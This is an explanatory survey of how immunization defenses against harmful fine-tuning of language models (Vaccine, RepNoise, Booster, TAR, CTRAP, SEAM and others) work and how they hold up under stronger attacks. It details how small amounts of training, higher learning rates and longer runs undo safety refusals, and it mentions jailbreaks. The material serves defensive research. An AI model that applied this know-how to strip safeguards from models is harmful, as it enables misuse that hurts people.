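# How Immunized Language Models Hold Up Under Stronger Fine-Tuning Attacks

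## Harmful fine-tuning and the meaning of a stronger attack

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine its predictions. Developers set the weights by training the network on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a step called safety alignment. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller dataset, usually to suit the model to a task such as tutoring or coding. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that makes a safety-aligned model comply with harmful requests, whether or not the person running it intended this.

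In alignment-stage immunization, a developer alters a model's training before releasing it or letting users fine-tune it, in the hope that harmful fine-tuning, meaning later training on harmful data, will not undo the model's refusals. Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR are examples of such defenses. Tests of them usually compare a defended model with an undefended one under the same attack, so a good result means little if the attack was weak. Interpreting these results requires defining what counts as a stronger attack and what exactly the defense is supposed to guarantee.

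### How a little training undoes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote fine-tuning as a search for a weight update. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the aligned model, and let the dataset pair prompts $x_i$ with target answers $a_i$. Training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

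This quantity is the loss. It is high when the model gives the target answers a low probability. When the targets are harmful answers, researchers call their average loss the harmful loss. Training lowers the loss in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

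The learning rate $\eta$ scales how far each step moves the weights. An epoch is one full pass through the data. Each step is computed the same way whether the training example is a harmful answer or a recipe.

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, even though its safety training had used thousands or millions of data points.

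Part of the explanation is that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with no safety alignment. The model produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Alignment can therefore get most of its effect by changing an answer's opening words. They also found that aligned and base models differ sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers produces its largest gradients on those same tokens. When they trained the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four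 and 87.9% after six.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner et al., 2024), which introduced RepNoise, cites earlier studies suggesting that safety training displaces harmful capabilities without replacing them. If that is right, the model still has those capabilities, and the attacker only has to recover them, which takes much less work than teaching them.

Harmless data can do damage too, which none of this quite explains. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric account in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that alignment depends on a small set of directions in weight space where the loss curves sharply, so that small movements along them greatly reduce safety. Training on an unrelated task at first moves the weights almost at right angles to those directions. But the curvature of the task's own loss bends the path, and the drift into the sensitive directions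 grows at least as fast as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The safety lost grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies that lower bound by 16. The proof covers only the early part of training and idealizes it as a continuous flow, so it is more useful as evidence that short, safe-looking runs can mislead than as a forecast for any particular model.

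### Where a defender can intervene

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts most defenses by when they act. Alignment-stage defenses change the model before anyone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning-stage defenses change the fine-tuning itself, for instance by mixing safety examples into the user's data. Post-fine-tuning defenses try to repair the model afterwards.

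*Antibody* (2026) notes that a defense fixed at alignment may lack the flexibility to cope with many fine-tuning steps or a large learning rate, whereas a repair made after fine-tuning gives the provider more control over what it deploys. But *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, points out that once people can download the weights, nobody can make them run a protective fine-tuning algorithm or a repair step. This leaves only the alignment-stage defense, which is already in the weights they download.

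### Who sets the training configuration

In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads data and the provider does the training. In Huang and colleagues' strict definition of this setting, a fraction $p$ of the user's data is harmful and the rest is ordinary, so $p = 0$ is benign fine-tuning. The user cannot choose the algorithm or the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate and number of epochs, chosen before training starts.

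That control is a form of protection. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, partly because they had seen that a rate this low kept harmfulness from rising much while the model still learned its task. A provider can also choose a low learning rate, but an attacker with a private copy of the weights has no reason to.

Actual services have been less strict than the definition. In 2023 OpenAI let GPT-3.5 Turbo customers set only the number of epochs. OpenAI's later *Fine-tuning best practices* tells users to raise a learning-rate multiplier if training does not converge, and OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference also lists batch size, the number of examples per step, as an option. OpenAI is now closing this service. Existing active customers can run training jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s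 self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum.

With open weights, the attacker is limited only by resources and chooses everything about the training: the data, learning rate, duration, optimizer, and whether to train all the weights or use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) states the current version of this threat model, in which the attacker controls the hyperparameters and has a given training budget. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers more finely into those who can only slip examples into someone else's training data, those who hold the weights, those who share poisoned LoRA-style add-ons, and those who use a service whose internals they cannot see.

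The main distinction for judging a defense is whether the attacker fine-tunes through a provider's service or has the open weights. A defense that survives an attacker who can choose any settings should also survive a service customer who uses the same data but has less control over the settings. But surviving 10% harmful data at the provider's learning rate may be no evidence that a defense would protect open weights.

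### The four immunization conditions

Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed the usual standard for success in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). It has four conditions.

The condition at issue in most of the disputes is resistance. Let $g$ be a measure of how harmful a model's answers are, and $\phi$ the highest value the defender will accept. The attacker starts from the immunized model and trains it on harmful data $D_{\text{harmful}}$; call the model after $t$ steps $M^*_{\theta[t]}$. The attack succeeds at the first step where $g$ passes $\phi$, and the defender picks the released weights $\theta$ to push that step as far back as possible:

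$$\max_{\theta}\ t(\theta), \qquad t(\theta) = \min\{\,t : g(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\}.$$

Under strong resistance, $g$ never passes $\phi$, however long the attacker trains, while under weak resistance it passes only after more steps than the attacker can run. A defense that moves the crossing from 10 steps to 1,000 improves weak resistance a hundredfold but still fails against an attacker who can run 1,001 steps.

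The strict choice of $\phi$ is the harmfulness of the ordinary aligned model before any attack. A looser choice accepts any defended model that is less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* allows the looser choice as a research goal for difficult datasets, but does not count meeting it as a defense.

The formula also omits the learning rate and the optimizer, although $t$ depends on both. Strictly, the minimum should be taken over every attack in scope as well as over steps. Much of the trouble with published results comes from testing a few configurations and treating the result as that minimum.

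The other conditions keep a defense from winning resistance cheaply:

- Stability: before any attack, the immunized model should do about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Without this condition, wrecking the model would count as a defense.
- Generalization: the defense should hold against harmful examples that the defender never saw. In-domain generalization means new examples of the same kind of harm. Cross-domain generalization is harder, for instance immunizing with toxic text and then facing an attack that uses harmful questions and answers.
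- Trainability: harmless fine-tuning should reach about the same performance in about the same number of steps as it would on the original model.

Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* includes it as a condition because people with harmless purposes would otherwise have a reason to break the defense. It is also the condition that makes the problem hard, because the defender wants fine-tuning to fail for the attacker and work for the honest customer, even though both can run the same algorithm with the same settings and differ only in their data.

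### What makes an attack stronger

An attacker can change any of the following, alone or together:

- Learning rate: a higher value moves the weights further at each step.
- Duration: more steps, which means either more epochs over the same examples or a longer run through new ones.
- Optimizer: the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW, a common choice, adapts the step size for each weight; plain gradient descent does not.
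- Schedule: the plan by which the learning rate changes during a run, such as a gradual rise (warmup) followed by a slow decay.
- Amount of harmful data: the number of harmful examples or, in a mixed dataset, their share $p$.
- Kind of harmful data: examples from a source or category of harm that the defender did not use. When the data come from the defender's own source, the attack is in-distribution.
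- Benign-looking data: examples with no openly harmful content, which may be ordinary task data or text that someone chose or wrote because it weakens refusals.

A higher learning rate can substitute for more training examples. Rosati and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat whose harmfulness score began at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ raised the score to 0.47. Using ten times as many examples at that rate raised it to 0.74, and doubling the rate with the original 1,000 examples raised it to 0.73. A defender who tests large datasets only at a low learning rate has therefore tested a narrower range of attack strengths than the number of examples suggests.

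Raising the learning rate strengthens an attack only up to a point. Nguyen and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a gradient step lowers the loss if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the maximum curvature of the loss. Larger steps can overshoot. In a real model, too high a learning rate can cause capability collapse, a loss of fluency or general ability that leaves the attacker with nothing useful. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore recommends testing the whole range of learning rates, from one too low for any learning to one high enough to ruin the model. Hossain and colleagues automate the search by trying 40 configurations for each pairing of a model with an attack. They report the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The strongest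 attack found this way can differ from one defended model to the next.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Whether a successful attack refutes a defense depends on what its designers claimed. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish two ways of framing risk. Safety work usually minimizes expected harm over the situations likely to arise. Security work minimizes the most harm an adversary can cause. For fine-tuning, with $P$ the distribution of what users actually do, $A$ the set of attacks in scope, and $M^*_a$ the immunized model after fine-tuning run $a$, the two quantities are

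$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\,[\,g(M^*_a)\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A}\ g(M^*_a).$$

An attacker who knows about a failure can trigger it every time, even if ordinary use triggers it only one time in a million.

An average-case claim might be that fewer customers will accidentally remove their model's safeguards, or that a typical attacker will need more resources. It can still be true if an attack succeeds, as long as that attack is rare in practice. A worst-case claim is that no attacker in scope succeeds, so a single successful attack disproves it. Failed attacks support it only to the extent that testers searched for attacks that work. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, acknowledge that a defense may be useful because it increases the resources attackers need on average, even if it gives no worst-case protection.

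A worst-case claim can be limited to a defined set of attacks. Qi and colleagues compare such claims with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim for a fine-tuning defense would specify the permitted kinds of training, the range of learning rates, the maximum number of steps and the sources of data. The defense would have to withstand every attack within those limits. The claim wouldn't cover other attacks, so it would be unfair to fault the defense for failing against them.

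The limits set on an attack can decide whether a defense appears to work. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On the open model Qwen3-8B, it held harmfulness after the attack to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the full-strength attack, every version they tested, tuned or not, reached at least 0.82. They also cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who observed that papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while tests by other researchers found that state-of-the-art defenses withstand several hundred.

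## How the main defenses work and what they were reported to resist

Immunizing a model means training it against an attack that hasn't happened yet, so the training needs a stand-in for the attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defenses and sorts them by that stand-in into four general forms of training objective, called templates.

All four defenses include an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful prompts and still does well on harmless ones. In the formulas below, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the harmful loss and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on harmless tasks, so a lower $\mathcal{L}_c$ means a more capable model. $D_h$ and $D_c$ are the harmful and harmless data, and the constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms.

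- A bounded perturbation: the defender looks for weights that stay aligned under the worst change $\delta$ from a limited set $\Delta$. The objective is $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$. Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA and SAM-based unlearning take this form.
- A fixed representation: the defender tries to remove the structure in the model's internal activations that harmful fine-tuning would use, as it exists at the time of the defense. The objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$, where $R_{\text{purge}}$ measures how much of that structure is left. RepNoise takes this form.
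- A short simulated attack: the defender runs some harmful training, arrives at weights $\theta'$, and penalizes an unwanted property of the model found there. The objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$. Booster, TAR and CTRAP take this form.
- A trained link between harm and capability: the defender adds a term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$ that is low when progress on harmful data would damage performance on harmless data. SEAM and SDD take this form.

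The templates simplify. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the model's activations and not its weights.

Zloczower and colleagues also divide the defenses by intended effect. Anchoring defenses are meant to stop the attacker's training from making the model harmful. Self-destruction defenses are meant to make that training ruin the model's general ability, so the attacker is left with nothing useful. They argue that both kinds protect only against the attacker specified in the defense's objective, and that nothing enforces this protection once someone else has the weights.

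### Training under a bounded perturbation

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) developed *Vaccine* after measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They aligned a Llama-2-7B model, fine-tuned it on user data with a growing share of harmful examples, and compared its embeddings on the alignment data before and after fine-tuning. As the harmful share rose, the embeddings moved further and the model gave more harmful answers. They called the movement harmful embedding drift and conjectured that it breaks alignment because the moved embeddings may no longer carry the right information about the prompt. They showed that drift and harmfulness rise together, but not that one causes the other.

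The drift follows directly from fine-tuning. If part of a layer computes $Wx$ from its input $x$, and fine-tuning changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the output becomes $Wx + \Delta W x$, and the second term is the drift. Vaccine adds an artificial drift during alignment and trains the model to refuse in spite of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i;\ \theta, \epsilon).$$

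Here $x_i$ is a harmful prompt, $y_i$ is a safe answer, and $\epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_L)$ is the set of perturbations added to the embeddings of the model's $L$ layers. The limit $\rho$ applies to their combined size. Finding the exact worst perturbation would be too expensive, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as linear in $\epsilon$, which makes the worst perturbation point along the gradient. One training step then goes as follows:

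1. Run a batch of harmful prompts and safe answers through the model, and compute the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to the embedding at each layer $l$.
2. Set $\epsilon_l = \rho\, g_l / \|(g_1, \dots, g_L)\|$.
3. Run the same batch again with $\epsilon_l$ added at every layer, and compute the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that second gradient.

The extra pass roughly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama-2-7B, but seems worth the added time. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed perturbation with random noise, one setting gave a harmful-answer rate 7 points higher and task accuracy almost 20 points lower than a comparable setting of Vaccine. Vaccine needs refusals but no harmful answers.

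Huang and colleagues assume the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service. In the main test, the customer's 1,000 examples mixed data from SST2, a film-review sentiment task, with harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers that people labeled safe or unsafe. The provider trained a LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. A moderation model then checked the answers to new harmful prompts, and the harmfulness score was the percentage of answers it flagged.

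After fine-tuning on data that was 5% harmful, a model with ordinary supervised alignment gave harmful answers to 52.6% of the prompts, compared with 42.8% for the Vaccine model. This 9.8-point difference is the main improvement the paper reports, and it shrank to 3.4 points with 20% harmful data. Vaccine also lowered task accuracy by 1.8 points on the 5% mixture. Even after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the prompts.

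Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, asked whether every layer needs the perturbation. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, perturbing about the first 20 gave a harmfulness score of 14.6%, against 23.75% for perturbing them all. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data. Liu and colleagues therefore used gradient size as a guide to which layers matter for safety. Their method, T-Vaccine, gives layer $l$ the selection probability

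$$p_l = \frac{\|g^{h}_l\|_2}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\|g^{h}_k\|_2},$$

where $g^h_l$ is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to that layer's embedding. The defender recomputes these probabilities at regular intervals. At each training step, the defender draws a few layers (eight in the main experiments), freezes the others, and carries out Vaccine's two passes on the drawn layers alone. Only those layers receive a perturbation and only their weights change. Unlike Vaccine, this requires some harmful answers, and Liu and colleagues used 200.

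The T-Vaccine tests used the same kind of attacker, a customer who submits 1,000 examples on which the provider fine-tunes the model for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. With 10% harmful data on Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness scores were 30.9% for ordinary alignment, 23.8% for Vaccine and 15.0% for T-Vaccine. Averaged over harmful shares from zero to 40%, they were 39.5%, 28.0% and 19.8%. Accuracy on the film-review task at 10% harmful data was 92.4% with T-Vaccine and 95.0% with ordinary alignment. T-Vaccine also cut memory use from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, little enough for a consumer graphics card.

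Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) perturbs the weights themselves and concentrates on the refusals most likely to disappear. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, observed that harmful fine-tuning erases some refusals much more readily than others. Largely the same refusals were lost whether the user data contained 0%, 10% or 20% harmful examples, and the refusals lost also overlapped substantially across three different tasks. Because of this consistency, the researchers could identify the fragile refusals in advance. They fine-tuned an aligned model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data, and marked an alignment example as vulnerable if the model's answer to it ever changed from safe to harmful.

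They then aligned the model with the examples split into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group. With $\ell_i$ the ordinary loss on group $i$, the group's objective is

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|},$$

and training minimizes the larger of the two values, $\min_\theta \max_i f_i(\theta)$. At each step, a sampler draws one group and takes examples from it. The defender computes the perturbation that most raises that group's loss, makes the sampler more likely to return to groups with a high $f_i$, and updates the weights to lower $f_i$. The setting $\lambda$ climbs from 0 to 1 over the run, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under perturbation. Chen and colleagues assumed a service customer as the attacker. On four fine-tuning tasks,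 they reported lower harmfulness scores than the defenses they compared it with, and no loss of task performance.

Unlearning methods have a related aim. They train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, and the corresponding attack is to teach it back. Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general technique for finding weights where the loss is flat, to this problem. In simplified form the objective is

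$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted content and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ protects everything else. A SAM step moves the weights a limited distance in the direction that most undoes the forgetting, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The claim was that a model in a flat region would be harder to reteach. Zloczower and colleagues later tested an adaptation of this method in which the content to forget was harmful answers from BeaverTails, so their results are about refusals and not the biology knowledge for which Fan and colleagues built it.

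### Removing harmful representations

Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to give open-weight models weak resistance, so that an attack takes more steps than the attacker can run. If safety training leaves harmful capabilities in place, as they argued, then a defense has to remove what the attacker would otherwise recover. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + a\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - b\,\log \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

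The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless answers, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. The harmful loss, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, has a minus sign, so training raises it, a technique called gradient ascent. The logarithm keeps it from dominating the other terms. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. The constants $a$ and $b$ balance the three terms.

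Gradient ascent alone teaches the model not to produce harmful answers, but its activations can still contain the information needed to produce them. Rosati and colleagues describe this using mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. Let $X$ be the harmful text, $Z$ the activations it causes and $Y$ the harmful output. Ascent reduces the information that $Z$ contains about $Y$. Matching $Z$ to noise also reduces the information that $Z$ contains about $X$, and no output computed from $Z$ can contain more information about $X$ than $Z$ does. Their proof that this makes harmful weights harder to reach leaves out the randomness of training and one term describing the shape of the loss, so it helps explain the design but does not guarantee that the defense works.

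An experiment supports the noise term more directly. After an attack with 1,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-5}$, a model defended with only the stability and ascent terms had a harmfulness score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.10 when the defense also included the noise term.

To compare activations with noise, RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. With $k$ a function that gives the similarity of two vectors, $z$ and $z'$ drawn from the activations, and $n$ and $n'$ drawn from the noise,

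$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)].$$

This is zero when the two distributions match, for the Gaussian $k$ that Rosati and colleagues used. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. Mask the tokens that the two versions share, so that the question itself escapes the noise and ascent terms.
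2. Compute the stability loss on the safe versions.
3. Run the harmful versions and record the activations at every layer. At each layer, compute the MMD to freshly drawn noise, and feed the activations straight into the model's output stage to get a harmful loss for that layer.
4. Average both quantities over the layers, combine them with the stability loss, and update the weights.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for one epoch, at learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$. After the six attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 for harmfulness, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. In a second test, they trained the model to write toxic text, using 351 examples for four epochs. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model scored 0.71 for toxicity and the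 RepNoise model 0.07.

RepNoise also appeared to meet the other immunization conditions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%. After harmless fine-tuning on five tasks that involve turning text into structured data, the defended and undefended models scored within 0.01 of each other.

In the main tests of RepNoise, the defender had trained on the same harmful examples that the attacker used, which is the best case for a defense. Rosati and colleagues therefore also withheld whole categories of harm, such as crime or privacy violations, from the defense's training and attacked with those. No score rose above 0.14. But the withheld examples still came from BeaverTails, and Rosati and colleagues present RepNoise as a defense against in-distribution attacks only. They also report that they could defeat it with higher learning rates and more data.

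### Training against a simulated attack

The Vaccine team and two more colleagues took a different approach in their next defense. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, noted that harmful fine-tuning works by reducing the harmful loss, and tried to make each step reduce it less. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ f(\theta) + \lambda\left(h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right),$$

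where $f$ is the loss on safe answers and $h$ is the harmful loss. The second $h$ is the harmful loss after one simulated attack step. Dividing the gradient by its own length fixes the size of that step at $\alpha$, however steep the loss is. The term in large brackets is thus the amount by which one harmful step would lower the harmful loss.

For small $\alpha$, that amount is approximately $\alpha \|\nabla h(\theta)\|$, so Booster mainly flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. It does not require that loss to be high, and the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the ordinarily aligned model. During an attack, however, the Booster model's loss fell slowly, while the other model's fell sharply and ended well below it.

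The exact gradient of this objective involves second derivatives, which cost too much to compute for a large model. Huang and colleagues leave them out and use the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[\nabla f(\theta_t) + \lambda\left(\nabla h(\theta_t) - \nabla h(\theta'_t)\right)\right],$$

with $\theta'_t$ the weights after the simulated step. Each update takes three passes through the model. The defender computes the gradient on a batch of safe answers, then the gradient on a batch of harmful answers, takes the simulated step, and computes the harmful gradient again at $\theta'_t$. Only the combined update changes the actual weights. Alignment took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment.

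Booster, like Vaccine, is designed for an attacker who is a customer of a fine-tuning service and uploads partly harmful data. The provider has 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful answers; the harmful ones come from the same source as the customer's but are different examples. In the default test on Llama-2-7B, the customer uploaded 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and the provider trained on the film-review task for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The harmfulness score was 33.7% with ordinary alignment and 8.3% with Booster, and task accuracy was almost identical. Across harmful shares from zero to 20%, Booster averaged 10.9%, Vaccine 28.2% and RepNoise 31.0%.

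The gain was 25 points for film reviews, 8 for grade-school mathematics and 4 for general instructions. It also varied by model, with the score falling from 64.3% to 11.2% on Google's Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Results depended on the settings too. Raising the simulated step $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the Llama score to 72.4%, which was worse than with no defense. The simulation needed more than 20 harmful examples, and 50 were enough.

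TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates a longer attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who has the weights and can train them in any way, within a compute limit of, say, 500 fine-tuning steps. They exclude attackers who can spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model originally, since those attackers could build their own. The method borrows from meta-learning, in which developers choose starting weights so that later training will go well. Here the defender chooses them so that the attacker's training will go badly:

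$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_a)\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $A$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\theta_a$ is the model's weights after attack $a$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the model's activations away from their values before this training.

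The defender first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. Each training step after that has this order:

1. Starting from the current weights, run a simulated attack of up to 64 fine-tuning steps.
2. At regular points along the attack, compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ on one held-out batch, and add these gradients up.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and compute the gradient of the retain loss.
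4. Update those weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

In the last step, the defender computes the tamper-resistance gradient at the attacked weights but applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack had shifted them by a fixed amount. This approximation avoids differentiating through the whole attack.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximizing the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it very high for the first few steps, but it then fell quickly. To remove dangerous knowledge, they instead maximized entropy, which is highest when the model gives every next token the same probability. This eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run. For refusals, they used a preference loss, which rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

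In the best-known experiments, which tested hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues defended Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR and ran up to 26 attacks on it. The attacks differed in learning rate, schedule, optimizer, batch size, data and whether the attacker trained all the weights, and most ran for 500 steps. They measured success with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the best of the other defenses averaged 61.3%. The TAR model also averaged 27.1% in chemical security and 28.6% in cybersecurity, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for the undefended model.

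This protection reduced the models' general abilities. The biosecurity version scored 54.7% on MMLU questions outside that field, down from 67.3%, and the three versions lost an average of 10.6 points.

The reported gain was much smaller for refusals, which are closer to the subject of harmful fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues again trained against 64-step attacks and tested five attacks, then measured how often known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded. The average success rate was 72.5% for the original Llama model and 63.9% for TAR in the results table (61.7% in the text). TAR also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. The claim that TAR is robust for hundreds of steps therefore applies much more to its knowledge safeguards than to its refusals.

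Two further experiments help show how far TAR's protection carries over from simulated attacks to real ones. In the first, the simulated attacks ranged from 8 to 64 steps, and longer ones kept the attacker's loss high for longer, well past the simulated length. The second addressed a weakness in an earlier version of TAR against attackers who trained on harmless data before switching to biosecurity text. Adding a 64-step attack of that kind to the simulations cut the model's accuracy after the 500-step version of the attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. The protection could therefore extend to much longer attacks, but the kinds of attack it covered depended on which ones the defender had simulated.

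### Making harmful training damage the model

The self-destruction defenses, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, rely on the attacker wanting a model that is useful as well as harmful. They don't need to keep the loss on harmful data high if lowering it ruins the model's other abilities. Zloczower and colleagues describe how each defense is meant to cause this damage.

CTRAP, from Biao Yi and colleagues, has the same structure as Booster but a different penalty. The defender simulates one harmful training step to reach weights $\theta'$, then trains the model so that at $\theta'$ it would answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token $e$. Written out in terms of the simulated-attack template, the objective is roughly

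$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\left[-\log p(e \mid x;\ \theta')\right].$$

Each training step therefore computes the ordinary alignment gradient, simulates a harmful step, and computes a gradient at the resulting weights that pushes them towards collapse. The alignment term keeps the model working normally at the released weights $\theta$. The training is meant to make the model collapse under an attacker's real updates.

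SEAM, from Yuhui Wang and colleagues, does without a simulated attack and works on the directions of two gradients. It adds the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}} = \cos\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta),\ \nabla \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\right),$$

which is lowest when the harmful and harmless gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ along $-\nabla \mathcal{L}_h$ changes the loss on harmless tasks by approximately $-\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_c \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_h$. If the cosine is negative, this is positive, and the model gets worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. At each step the defender computes both gradients on their separate batches and adjusts the weights to make them more opposed. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss, so it includes some anchoring. The calculation holds for small steps near the weights where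 the defender set up the opposition. Whether it still holds after many steps is an empirical question.

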